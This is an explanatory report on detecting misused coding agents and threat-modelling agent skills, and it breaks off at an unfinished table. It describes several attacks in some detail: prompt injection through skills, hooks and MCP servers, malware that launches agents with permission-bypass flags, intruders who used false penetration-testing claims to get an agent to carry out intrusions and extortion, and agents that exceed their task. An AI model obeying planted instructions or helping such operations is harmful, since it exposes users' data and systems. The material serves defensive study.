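# Detection rules for misused coding agents and threat models for agent skills

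## What coding agents, skills and detection rules are

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a task a user describes in ordinary language. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They run on developers' laptops and on the servers that build and test software automatically, with the permissions of whoever started them. Users can extend them with skills, which are folders of instructions and often scripts, and can install skills written by strangers as easily as those written by colleagues.

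Security teams use detection rules to find misuse of computers. These rules are written conditions on files or logged events that raise an alert when something meets them. Coding agents make misuse harder to detect this way, because a developer's agent that installs a package, reads a configuration file and opens a network connection produces much the same events as an intruder doing those things. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, attribute the difficulty to the prompt. An ordinary program's code limits what it can do, so a defender can learn its normal behaviour and alert on departures. An agent's behaviour follows from its prompt, which changes with every task, so in this respect the agent is more like a person at a keyboard than a program.

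### The agent loop

The language model only produces text. The program around it does everything else by repeating a short cycle called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, using the example of a user who asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

Codex first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, definitions of the tools the model may request, a note on the folders the agent may write to, the current directory and, at the end, the user's message. One of the tools, `shell`, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. Codex sends the prompt to the model over the network, and the model replies with either a final answer or a tool request. In Bolin's example, it requests `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex starts a process to run the command, appends the request and the output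 to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The model can then request another command or an edit. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message for the user and no further request.

So the agent sends the contents of the README to the model in the same prompt as the user's instructions. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight it should have, but Hernández and Lo Prete argue that current models do not robustly separate instructions from data. This makes prompt injection possible, where the agent reads material containing instructions and the model follows them as if the user had written them.

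The cycle is also fast. Hernández and Lo Prete recorded a session in which an agent repeated it five times in ten seconds, starting a new shell for each command and discarding it afterwards. The developer saw only one reply, but the operating system's kernel logged 64 calls to `execve`, the request a process makes to start a program.

Each of those shells normally has the privileges of the user who started the agent. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that the agent can run any command the user could run. If the user can read a folder of cloud credentials or push code to a company's repository, the shell can too.

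A coding agent's own controls are the main limit on what it can do. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before each file edit and shell command. Recent versions start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. A permission-bypass flag lets an agent act without asking for approval; Claude Code's is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic's documentation, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, warns that letting the model run arbitrary commands can lead to data loss or theft through prompt injection, and advises using the flag in a container without internet access. Codex adds a sandbox that limits file and network access. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

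Hernández and Lo Prete argue that such controls are on the wrong side of a trust boundary, because the agent's code enforces them from within the agent's own process, and a manipulated agent may switch them off. They work for Sysdig, which sells monitoring from outside that process, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The argument is strong against approval prompts but weaker where an agent has the operating system confine a shell. The kernel then enforces the limits, though the agent's code still determines which shells are confined.

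### Skills, hooks, MCP servers and plugins

A skill is a folder that contains at least one file, `SKILL.md`. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025, and one skill can now serve several different agents. The documentation from Anthropic includes a small harmless example, codebase-visualizer, which draws an interactive map of a project's files. The folder holds `SKILL.md` and a Python script. Shortened, the `SKILL.md` looks like this:

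```
---
name: codebase-visualizer
description: Generate an interactive collapsible tree visualization ...
allowed-tools: Bash(python3 *)
---

python3 ${CLAUDE_SKILL_DIR}/scripts/visualize.py .
```

The lines between the dashes are metadata. The name identifies the skill, and the model uses the description to determine what the skill does and when to use it. Everything below the second row of dashes is the body, which contains instructions in ordinary text, shortened here to the command that starts the script.

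An agent loads these parts at different times, which Agent Skills' *Specification* calls progressive disclosure. At startup, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into the prompt, using about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or word fragment, the unit in which a model processes text). If the user then asks for an overview of an unfamiliar project, the model matches the request to the skill's description and the agent loads the whole body, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. Following the instructions in the body, the model requests the Python command, and the agent runs the script.

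The model can run the script without its source code entering the prompt. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) presents this as an efficiency, since a script can extract the fields of a PDF form without the model having to read either the script or the PDF. For a defender it is also a gap, because the model can run code it has never seen, and any caution it shows then depends on the skill's description and body.

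The `allowed-tools` line gives the model permission to use the listed tools without asking the user, but doesn't restrict it to those tools. While the skill is active, `Bash(python3 *)` lets the model run any command that begins with `python3` without asking, not just the bundled script. Every other tool remains available under the user's usual settings. Claude Code has a separate field, `disallowed-tools`, for removing tools. The specification still marks `allowed-tools` as experimental, and not all agents support it.

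Claude Code can also depart from the loop by running a command without a prior tool request, which matters for logging. A skill can contain a line that the program executes while it prepares the skill's text. Anthropic's example, summarize-changes, uses such a line to run `git diff HEAD`, which lists the user's uncommitted edits, and the model receives only the output.

A hook is a command that the agent runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call, without depending on the model. Anthropic gives the example of a hook that inspects each shell command and blocks those containing `rm -rf`, which deletes folders without confirmation. Hooks can also do harm, because command hooks run with the user's full permissions. In an interactive session, Claude Code does not run hooks from settings files until the user agrees to trust the folder. When a script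 starts a session with the `-p` option, Claude Code treats the folder as trusted without asking and runs hooks that somebody committed to the repository.

An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools or data to an agent through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. The model chooses from a list that includes the shell and the server's tools. Bolin gives the example of a weather forecast tool. The server can change its list of tools during a session, so a review at installation covers only the tools it offered then.

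Anthropic describes a plugin as a directory of skills, hooks, MCP servers and other components that Claude Code installs and loads as one unit, usually from an online catalogue. A user who installs a plugin for one skill may therefore also get a hook that runs at the start of every session. Some plugins register hooks as JavaScript functions that run inside Claude Code's process. Calling such a function doesn't start a new program, so a rule that watches for new programs won't detect the call.

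A threat model organizes these attack routes before anyone writes a detection rule. It identifies what needs protection, who might attack it, how they could do so, and where the trust boundaries are. For a coding agent on a laptop, the things to protect include source code and login tokens, and the possible attackers include the author of any skill, repository or web page that the agent reads. A trust boundary is crossed when untrusted text enters the prompt or an untrusted script starts under the user's account. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* applies this method to untrusted skills.

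### How detection rules work

Sigma is a format for rules over log events. Its rules are short text files, and converters translate them into the query languages of different logging systems. The following rule, written here as an illustration, looks for Claude Code starting with its approval prompts switched off:

```yaml
title: Claude Code started without approval prompts
logsource:
  category: process_creation   # events in which a program starts
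  product: linux
detection:
  selection:
    CommandLine|contains: '--dangerously-skip-permissions'
  known_runner:
    User: 'build-bot'          # account for automated builds
  condition: selection and not known_runner
level: medium
```

The `logsource` lines restrict the rule to program starts on Linux machines. Under `detection`, `selection` matches any event whose command line contains the flag, and `known_runner` matches events from an account that this imaginary company uses for automated builds, where the flag is normal. The `condition` combines the two, so the rule raises an alert when the flag is present and the account is not the build account. The `level` indicates how urgent the alert is.

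Hernández and Lo Prete use the same idea in one of their own rules, and say its main advantage is that the alert fires before the agent has executed anything. But the rule only works if a loss of oversight appears on the command line. Claude Code users can also approve commands in advance in a settings file, and the rule would miss those approvals.

A YARA rule lists strings or byte patterns and a condition, such as that a file contains at least two of them. A scanner applies the rule to the contents of each file in a folder, so it can check a skill before anyone runs it. YARA rules work well on known malicious scripts and hostile web addresses. They work less well on the body of `SKILL.md`, because an author can phrase the same instruction in many ways and a model can interpret all of them.

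Falco monitors a running machine by matching rules against system calls, the requests a program must make to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A rule can alert when a program other than the agent opens the folder where the agent keeps its login tokens. Falco can detect the system calls that follow a prompt injection but not the injection itself, which happens inside the model, often on another company's servers. Hernández and Lo Prete see this as an advantage, because one rule can cover different attacks. A poisoned README and a hostile MCP server, for example, may both end with the agent's process reading a file it should not read.

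Many of these rules depend on process ancestry, the chain of programs that started one another. If a developer opens a terminal and starts Claude Code, and the model requests a Python script, the chain runs from terminal to shell to Claude Code to a second shell to Python. An event that records only Python and the shell that started it looks the same whether the developer or the agent ran the script. A rule can distinguish the two by tracing the chain further back, but only if it can recognise the agent, and each of the three agents appears in a different form among a computer's processes. Ancestry also misses the agent if it schedules a job for the next morning, because the scheduler starts that job and the agent is not in the chain.

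Two numbers describe how well a rule performs. Precision is the share of its alerts that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that raise an alert:

precision = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

recall = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + missed cases)

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions in a month, 10 of them malicious. A detection rule fires on 8 of the 10, so its recall is 80%. It also fires on 1% of the 9,990 ordinary sessions, which makes about 100 false alerts. Its precision is therefore 8 in 108, or about 7%, and an analyst will find nothing wrong in about thirteen of every fourteen alerts. Precision is this low because attacks are rare, so a test on equal numbers of malicious and ordinary sessions can make a rule look much more precise than it would be in use.

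### Four meanings of "malicious coding agent"

The phrase "misused coding agents" covers four situations that call for different responses. An attacker may direct an agent from their own machine. Malware on a victim's computer may run an agent the victim has installed. An agent that its user started for a legitimate purpose may be misled by something it reads. And an agent may exceed its task with no attacker present, for example by deleting files or using credentials without being told to.

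Investigators have three main records. The first is the session transcript. Claude Code, for example, writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file under `~/.claude/projects/`. The second is the operating system's process and system-call events, which are available only if someone has set up a way to collect them. The third is the conversation as received by the model's provider. Codex sends the accumulated conversation with each request, but OpenAI does not keep the data of customers who have opted for "zero data retention".

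| Case | Session transcript | Process and system-call events | Requests to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker directs the agent | On the attacker's machine | At the target, the effects of the commands, with no agent in the ancestry | Under the attacker's account |
| Malware starts the agent | On the victim's machine, opening with a prompt the user never typed | An agent whose parent is an unfamiliar program, perhaps with a permission-bypass flag | Usually under the victim's account |
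| Agent misled by what it reads | An honest request, then the planted text, then the tool calls that followed | A normal start, then unexpected file reads or connections | Under the user's account |
| Agent exceeds its task | An honest request and no planted text, with tool calls that go beyond the request | A normal start, then unexpected file reads or connections | Under the user's account |

When an attacker works from outside, the target's logs may not show that an agent was involved, and the provider is in the best position to notice. An intruder who has already broken into a computer and starts an agent there leaves the traces listed in the malware row.

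A defender cannot tell a misled agent from one that exceeded its task using process events alone, since both began normally and ended with the same kind of file access. The transcript can show the difference, if it survives. It is an ordinary file, and Hernández and Lo Prete note that any process running under the same user can reach the agent's folder, so a careful defender copies transcripts to another machine. The difference matters because planted text may also be reaching other people's agents, whereas an agent that overstepped by itself calls for narrower permissions. An agent can overstep because it has lost a restriction that the user stated at the outset. When a conversation outgrows the model's limit, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost.

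Malicious code in a hook or in a skill's script most resembles the case of the misled agent, although the model may have read nothing hostile. The transcript is a weaker record of this code than the system-call events are. A hook runs without any request from the model, and Claude Code writes the details of its execution to a separate debug log, which the user has to switch on. For a bundled script, the transcript contains the command that started it and its output. If the script also read a file or opened a connection without printing anything about it, only the system-call events show that.

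## August to November 2025: malware and intruders start using coding agents

On 26 August 2025 an attacker published altered versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, on npm, the public catalogue from which developers install JavaScript packages. Like many earlier malicious packages, the altered versions stole login tokens. They also started any of three coding agents they found on the victim's machine, with approval prompts switched off, and had the agent search the disk for more. Kurmi (2025) analysed the packages the next day in *s1ngularity* and called this the first known case of malware using developers' own AI assistants in such an attack.

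### The Nx compromise

*S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is Nx's own account of how the attacker got in. Nx keeps its code on GitHub, which also runs automated jobs for the project. One job checked the title of every proposed change and put it into a shell command without cleaning it first, so a stranger could put commands in a title and GitHub would run them. The job held no secrets, but it could change the repository and start other jobs, including the one that publishes Nx and holds the npm token. The attacker used it to make the publishing job send the token out. The team had already removed the faulty job from its main branch, but Kurmi thinks the attacker found it on an outdated branch.

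The token let the attacker publish directly to npm, so the packages lacked provenance, a signed record of the build that produced a package. That is how the Nx team knew that its own pipeline had not made them. But npm installs packages even without provenance, and it was a user who raised the alarm, about two hours after the first release. Strumpflohner puts the exposure at four hours and Kurmi at five hours and twenty minutes. In Kurmi's timeline, npm removed the bad versions of the main package after a little over four hours and Nx revoked the compromised account's access about an hour later, which explains the difference. npm was still removing related packages that morning. Developers download Nx four million times a week by Kurmi's count and about six million by Strumpflohner's.

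A package on npm can specify a command that runs as soon as its installation finishes. In the altered versions the command was `node telemetry.js`, and the script did the following:

1. It stopped at once on Windows, so only Linux and macOS users were at risk.
2. It collected environment variables (settings that often include passwords), the user's npm token, and the user's GitHub token, which it got by running GitHub's own command-line tool as `gh auth token`.
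3. It checked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q, and started each one it found with that agent's permission-bypass flag and a prompt. The prompt told the agent to search the disk and write the paths of interesting files to `/tmp/inventory.txt`.
4. It created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the results there.
5. It added a shutdown command to the files that a terminal reads when it opens, so that each new terminal would try to switch the computer off.

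Some victims ran the malicious release of Nx just by opening the VS Code editor during those hours. The Nx Console extension checked the current version of Nx whenever it started, and the check downloaded and ran the newest release.

### What the agents added to the theft

Outsiders could measure the theft because the attackers had posted the stolen data publicly. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, draws on more than a thousand of the uploads, which Wiz collected before GitHub took them down. Over 1,700 users had secrets leaked, including more than 2,000 verified secrets. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories. In a second wave, the attackers used such tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts public.

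The plain JavaScript that read the tokens did most of the damage, and the coding agents added little. About half the victims had an agent installed, and many of those copies failed to run because of missing credit, expired credentials or broken settings. Claude refused almost a quarter of requests. Gemini refused less often, but its default restriction to the working directory blocked almost a quarter of its searches. In many other cases, an agent searched only the Nx package's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz concludes that the AI part stole data in under a quarter of cases, and it found fewer than 100 unique working secrets among the 20,000 files taken this way.

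The attacker changed the prompt twice in the few hours the packages were up. One version presented the agent as an authorised penetration tester, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals. A later version described a routine search for configuration files. Because a person was tuning the prompt during the attack, a detection rule that matches the exact wording of one version will probably miss the next.

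### A rule for agents that start during an installation

The flags are a steadier target than the prompt. All three versions of the malware used the same ones, and an agent that starts unsupervised in the middle of a package installation is hard to explain innocently. In Kurmi's test, `npm install` started `node telemetry.js`, which in turn started `gh auth token`; on a machine with an agent, the agent would start from the same script. A Sigma rule for this pattern, written here as an illustration, could look like this:

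```yaml
title: Coding agent started without approvals during a package installation
logsource:
  category: process_creation
  product: linux               # a second copy covers macos
detection:
  agent_claude:
    CommandLine|contains|all:
      - 'claude'
      - '--dangerously-skip-permissions'
  agent_gemini:
    CommandLine|contains|all:
      - 'gemini'
      - '--yolo'
  agent_q:
    CommandLine|contains|all:
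      - 'q chat'
      - '--trust-all-tools'
  installer:
    AncestorCommandLine|contains:   # the log collector must supply this
      - 'npm i'                     # also matches "npm install"
      - 'npm ci'
      - 'yarn'
  condition: 1 of agent_* and installer
level: high
```

Each `agent_` block matches when the command line contains both the agent's name and its flag. The `installer` block matches when any one of its three strings indicates a package installation further up the chain of programs. The `condition` line requires both `installer` and one `agent_` block to match.

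`AncestorCommandLine` is not a standard Sigma field. Sigma's usual program-start events include only the parent's command line, which here is `node telemetry.js`, and the next attacker will change that file name. A company would need logging software that records the whole chain of parent processes. Without it, the nearest substitute is a rule that fires when an agent starts with a bypass flag within a few minutes of an installation on the same machine, though this will also flag developers who happen to do both.

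Security vendors have published simpler rules that leave out the ancestry condition. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* covers Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and OpenCode, and fires whenever one of them starts with a bypass flag, no matter who or what started it. Splunk's *Linux Auditd AI CLI Permission Override Activated* covers only Claude and Gemini and is off by default. Neither rule covers Amazon Q, so both would have missed that part of the Nx attack, though only about 5% of the victims had Q. Both vendors warn of false alerts because people use the same flags in ordinary work. The ancestry condition is meant to remove most of these alerts.

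The way a rule matches text also affects its precision. Splunk's search looks for the flag anywhere in the command line, so a developer who starts Claude with a question about `--dangerously-skip-permissions` would set it off. The illustrative rule above has the same weakness as Splunk's. Elastic's rule compares whole arguments, so the question would not trigger it. A rule that relies on the program's name can also fail, because many of these agents are JavaScript programs. When Red Canary, another security company, ran an AI command-line tool, its process appeared in the log as `node`. Elastic's rule has extra conditions to handle such cases.

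The ancestry rule has larger gaps than these. It cannot fire on a machine without an agent, so however well written, it could not have caught much more than half of the Nx victims. A companion rule for `gh auth token` during an installation would have caught more. The malware uploaded data only if it could get a GitHub token, so all 1,700 leaks depended on that step. In the test, Kurmi's own monitoring tool flagged something similar, a connection to GitHub's API during `npm install`.

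The rule also misses Nx Console's users, because its version check used `npx`, which downloads and runs a package, and `npx` is not in the `installer` list. Adding it would cover them, but some developers also start their coding agent through `npx`, and those who use a bypass flag would then trigger a high-level alert.

This rule, like any that looks for flags, misses agents that skip approval because of a settings file or Claude Code's auto mode. An attacker can also avoid the flag by changing what the agent does when its user next opens it. *Mini Shai-Hulud Claude Code or VS Code Persistence Hook Injection Analytic* (Beardslee, 2026) describes a worm that did this in May 2026 by writing a hook into Claude Code's settings.

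Elastic's rule runs every five minutes. Splunk's default schedule is hourly and leaves out the latest ten minutes of events, so an alert may come ten to seventy minutes after the agent starts. The Nx script would probably have finished uploading by then, and the victim would mainly use the alert to identify which tokens to revoke.

### Intruders who ran Claude Code themselves

None of these rules helps when the agent runs on the attacker's computer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in the same month as the Nx attack, describes such a case. A criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, and then to extort them. The victims included hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

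The operator ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security testing tools. The instructions were in `CLAUDE.md`, a file that Claude Code reads at the start of a session and treats as standing guidance from its user. The file contained a cover story that the user was testing networks under official support contracts. It also listed preferred methods and a procedure for each new network. Claude Code then scanned thousands of VPN endpoints (the gateways through which staff connect from outside), looked for ways in, and collected passwords from inside the networks it entered. When Windows Defender recognised one of the operator's tools, Claude Code wrote altered versions of the tool.

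After a break-in, Claude Code also sorted the stolen records, worked out how much to demand from the victim's financial data, and wrote a ransom note that cited the victim's own figures. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. The operator threatened to publish the data and encrypted nothing, so victims did not see one familiar warning sign, the sudden rewriting of thousands of files.

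Anthropic, which had access to the conversations, banned the accounts, began building a classifier (an automated screen) for this kind of activity, added another detection method to its routine checks, and shared technical indicators with partners. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) says the company banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. Neither source explains how Anthropic discovered it, so other defenders cannot tell whether an automated check caught the operator, and how early, or whether an outsider tipped the company off.

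The second operation was espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company first detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and began to investigate. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it with "high confidence" to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and used Claude Code for everything from reconnaissance to gathering data for removal. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the operators posed as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests.

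Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own. Outsiders have no good way to check that figure, because it depends on conversations that Anthropic holds and because the share could be measured in commands, hours or decisions. Anthropic responded much as it had in August. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* lists account bans, warnings to the affected organisations, findings shared with governments and industry, and new classifiers, with tools for earlier detection still in development.

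Both groups told Claude that they were doing authorised security work. The Nx attacker made much the same claim but met refusals, possibly because the Nx prompt was a single message with no earlier context, whereas GTG-2002 backed every request with a long file of plausible working notes. Real testers also say they are doing penetration testing, so a provider cannot treat that claim as a sign of crime. Its classifier has to judge what the agent does over a whole session.

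### Rules for keys and prompts inside malware

Some malware contacts a language model directly, without a coding agent. It sends the model a prompt while it runs, gets back commands or code, and executes them. A conventional signature, which matches known malicious code, has little to work with here because the code may differ on every run. SentinelOne's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* (2025) starts from what such a program cannot easily do without. It needs access to a model, usually through an API key (a string that tells the provider which account to charge), and it needs a prompt. If the author has written both into the program, a YARA rule can find them:

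```
rule model_key_in_file
{
  strings:
    $anthropic = "sk-ant-api03"   // start of Anthropic's keys
    $openai    = "T3BlbkFJ"       // "OpenAI" in Base64 encoding
  condition:
    any of them
}
```

SentinelOne lists the two strings as fixed parts of the providers' keys; the rule around them is an illustration. The company's research team ran rules of this kind over a year of files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. More than 7,000 files matched, containing over 6,000 different keys. Almost all the files were harmless and matched because developers had left their keys in their software. About half were Android apps. The rule therefore has very low precision as a malware detector, but it is useful for cutting a very large collection down to a few thousand files that somebody can sort.

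The team grouped files that shared keys and began with those that held the most keys. The idea came from LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025 and linked to the Russian group APT28. LameHug has a model generate the Windows commands it uses to collect information. Its samples contain 284 different keys for the model-hosting site Hugging Face, which is more than an ordinary app needs. The extra keys presumably keep LameHug working when the site cancels some of them. The method worked, but SentinelOne found it slow.

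Searching for prompts worked better. SentinelOne's team looked for the typical structure of messages to a model, extracted the prompts, had a language model score each one as malicious or benign, and read the prompts with the worst scores. SentinelOne gives no error rates for the scoring, so the number of malicious prompts it missed is unknown.

The key search turned up a program the team named MalTerminal, which has OpenAI's GPT-4 write either ransomware or a reverse shell (a connection that gives an attacker control of the machine). The program uses an address that OpenAI retired in November 2023, so it was probably written before then and may be the earliest malware of this type. SentinelOne found no sign that anyone had used it against a victim, and thinks it may have been a demonstration or a tool for authorised testers.

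Google's threat intelligence group reported further cases in November 2025. PROMPTFLUX, a Windows script that still looked experimental, used Google's Gemini model to rewrite the script's code so that antivirus signatures would stop matching. The script contained its key, so the search for keys would have worked there too. The report also described LameHug, which it called PROMPTSTEAL, as the first malware Google had seen querying a model in a live operation.

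### NOVA, and what these rules miss

NOVA, an open-source tool by the security researcher Thomas Roccia, is meant to catch the paraphrases that YARA misses. It borrows YARA's layout for rules about prompts and adds two further kinds of condition. A simplified rule for the Nx prompts might be:

```
rule agent_searches_for_secrets
{
  keywords:
    $output = "/tmp/inventory.txt"
  semantics:
    $search = "search the disk and list files that may hold passwords" (0.6)
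  llm:
    $intent = "Does this text direct an agent to look for secrets to steal?"
  condition:
    keywords.$output or (semantics.$search and llm.$intent)
}
```

The keyword condition works as it would in YARA. It matches all three Nx prompts because each names that output file, but it fails if an attacker picks another file name. For the `semantics` condition, NOVA converts the sentence and the suspect prompt into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how close the two lists are. A match requires a closeness of at least 0.6. For the `llm` condition, NOVA gives a language model the question and the prompt. The `semantics` and `llm` conditions must both match here, because many innocent requests involve searching a disk.

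Both additions have drawbacks. A low similarity threshold matches harmless prompts, and a high one misses paraphrases. Having a model judge every prompt adds delay and expense, and its verdict may vary between runs and depends on how the prompt is framed. The last Nx prompt read like routine housekeeping, and a model could reasonably pass it. The model is also exposed to prompt injection because it reads text written by attackers. SentinelOne's scoring step has the same weakness.

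These methods need the key or the prompt in readable form. A scan of the file will miss a key or prompt that the malware downloads after it starts or keeps encrypted until then. A defender might still find the prompt in the computer's memory or in a log of network traffic, but few companies record either in enough detail.

Some malware contains no API key for a detection rule to find. The Nx script used the victim's own agent and account, so a rule that looks for keys would have missed it, but a rule that looks for prompts would have matched because the prompt was in plain text. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* points out that PromptLock, ransomware that turned out to be a university project, used a model on the local machine. PromptLock contained its prompts but needed no provider key, and there was no provider that might have refused the request or noticed the account.

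In 2026, the security company Arctic Wolf reported a larger count. It ran its own YARA rules for signs of AI over several malware collections and found 22,331 matching files from February 2025 to February 2026. About 8% (roughly 1,800 files) had code for calling a model while running, and about 7% (roughly 1,600) contained a model key. The two groups may overlap.

These are shares of the files that matched AI-related rules, so they don't measure how common such programs are among malware in general. Some of the rules are also loose. The one with the most matches, at 30%, looks for emoji in scripts. Arctic Wolf examined only 92 files by hand. Antivirus signatures had flagged nothing in 39% of the files, which the company takes as a sign of evasion or new construction, though some of those files could be harmless. Malware that called a model mostly used it for primitive tasks, such as making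 up file names or composing messages.

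## October 2025 to January 2026: the first threat models for skills

Anthropic released skills on 16 October 2025 for its chat apps, Claude Code and its API. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Skills* recommends them for specialised work, such as handling Excel files or following a company's brand guidelines. In the accompanying technical post, Anthropic warned that a malicious skill could lead Claude to leak data or take actions the user never intended. It advised people to install skills only from trusted sources and to read through any others first, looking for code dependencies and links to outside servers. Within two weeks, two groups of researchers had made harmful skills by slightly changing Anthropic's own.

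### Two altered skills

In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) added an instruction to Anthropic's skill for editing PowerPoint files. It told the agent to run a backup script after each edit, and the script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. When they asked Claude Code to change a slide, it requested permission to use the skill and then, twice, to run Python commands. They chose "don't ask again" whenever Claude Code offered it. When the model later called the backup script, Claude Code already had permission for that kind of command and ran it without asking. Its closing summary described the upload as a backup.

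Schmotz and colleagues establish that permission for a type of command also covers harmful commands of that type. The attack depends on a user who gives this standing permission and hasn't read every line of the skill. The paper doesn't report a success rate or estimate how many users behave this way.

The same skill failed in Claude's web version, which allowed outgoing traffic only to package managers. A second version got Claude to include a link in its answer. If the user opened the link, it would leak a password from the slides, because the limits on Claude's network access don't apply to the user's browser.

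Inga Cherny, a researcher at the network security company Cato Networks, reported the second case to Anthropic on 30 October and published it on 2 December. *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, 2025) describes how she added one function to Anthropic's GIF Creator skill. The function looked like a finishing step for the image, but it downloaded and ran another script. In her test environment, that script delivered MedusaLocker, a real ransomware program, which encrypted the machine's files after a single approval. According to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025), Claude reviewed the skill's visible code before running it but could not see the code the function would download later.

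Cherny calls the difference between what users approve and what a skill then does the "consent gap". Anthropic replied that skills are meant to execute code, that Claude warns users before running a skill, and that users are responsible for running only skills they trust. The reply is somewhat persuasive, because a careful reader of the altered skill would have found a function that fetches and runs outside code, which is what Anthropic tells people to look for. But that is a lot to expect of users who install a copy of a well-known skill because somebody recommended it on social media.

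Cherny also writes that the hidden steps ran without further prompts or logs. That can only be true of Claude's own records, because the operating system can still log the download, the new process and the rewriting of files. She recommends monitoring all three.

### Assets, adversaries and trust boundaries

A bad skill can threaten source code, documents and login tokens. It can also threaten the agent's settings and standing instructions, where a change affects every later session, and the accuracy of the agent's answers, which people act on.

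The obvious adversary is the skill's publisher, who controls everything in the folder. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two more: an attacker who takes over a harmless skill, for example by stealing its maintainer's account, and a careless developer who leaves a vulnerability. A complete model also needs to include the registry, because someone who controls it could deliver different files from the ones the author uploaded.

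A fourth adversary has no control over the skill but writes a document or web page that the skill opens, and can plant instructions there. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a demonstration in which retrieved content led an agent to act outside the declared scope of the skill that fetched it.

Attackers can get malicious skills into a company without access to its network. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), who worked with the toll-road company Transurban, describe three ordinary routes: developers download skills from public registries, clone repositories that contain them, and copy them from colleagues' projects. These skills rarely go through the code review and dependency scans that a company applies to its internal libraries.

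A skill can cross a trust boundary at five points:

1. At installation, a stranger's files arrive on the user's machine.
2. At the start of every session, its name and description enter the prompt.
3. When a request matches, the body follows.
4. A bundled script may then start under the user's account.
5. While the script runs, it may download code that nobody had when they reviewed the skill.

In the PowerPoint test, Claude Code asked for permission at the third and fourth points. There is no permission prompt at the second, and there was none at the fifth in Cherny's test.

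### The attack surfaces

Two published lists cover most of the routes across these boundaries. SafeDep lists 11 threats, and ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* lists 19 attack vectors in six groups. Both pages are undated, but the SafeDep page cites the survey by Liu and colleagues, so it dates from January 2026 or later.

People often choose a skill by its name, and both lists include lookalikes. ramimac.me adds that skill names have no namespaces, so nothing ties a name to one publisher, and that anyone can label a skill "official". The name also becomes the slash command that users type to start the skill, so a lookalike may run when someone types a familiar command.

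Both the description and the body can carry hostile instructions, and Schmotz and colleagues found that putting theirs in one or the other made no difference. A skill's author can also hide instructions from a human reviewer in HTML comments, which disappear when a website displays the file, or in invisible Unicode characters. Insecure example code in the body poses a slower risk, because a model may copy it into the user's own project, where it remains after the user deletes the skill.

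A skill's bundled scripts can also bring in harmful code through their dependencies. SafeDep gives the example of a code-formatting skill whose Python script is harmless but lists an outside package without a version number. Each time the skill runs, a tool called `uv` downloads the newest version of the package into a temporary environment and starts the script. The package is harmless when the skill is reviewed, but the attacker owns it and can publish a harmful version weeks later, which the skill will download the next time somebody formats a file.

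Remote links create the same problem without a package. If a skill fetches its configuration from a web address, whoever controls the address can change the contents after the review. SafeDep also warns about package names invented by a model, because an attacker can register such a name and wait for an agent to install the package.

Only SafeDep lists the `allowed-tools` line, which can remove the prompt at the fourth boundary, and the hijacking of a skill's repository through a stolen account or an abandoned project. A hijacker can send harmful updates to people who checked the original version. Tests later in 2026 covered changes made after approval.

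Both lists cover skills that write to files of standing instructions, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`. The ramimac.me list covers Claude Code's features in more detail. It includes hooks that run a command or send data to an outside server at each tool call, commands that run as soon as a skill loads, and subagents, which are separate model sessions whose tool calls don't appear in the main conversation.

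SafeDep treats a skill as a software package, and its list covers stolen maintainer accounts but not hooks. The ramimac.me list treats a skill as an add-on to Claude Code and covers hooks but not stolen maintainer accounts, so a defender would need both. Neither list includes attacks by a hostile registry or by the author of a document that the skill reads. The lists also don't rank threats by likelihood or identify the logs in which each attack would appear.

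### A worked example

Suppose a company installs `report-formatter`, an imaginary skill that turns drafts into Word documents in the company's style. Its folder contains `SKILL.md`, a Python script and a reference to one outside package. An employee asks Claude Code to format a quarterly report that includes pages from a supplier.

| Asset | Route | Consequence | Control | Log that would show the attack |
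|---|---|---|---|---|
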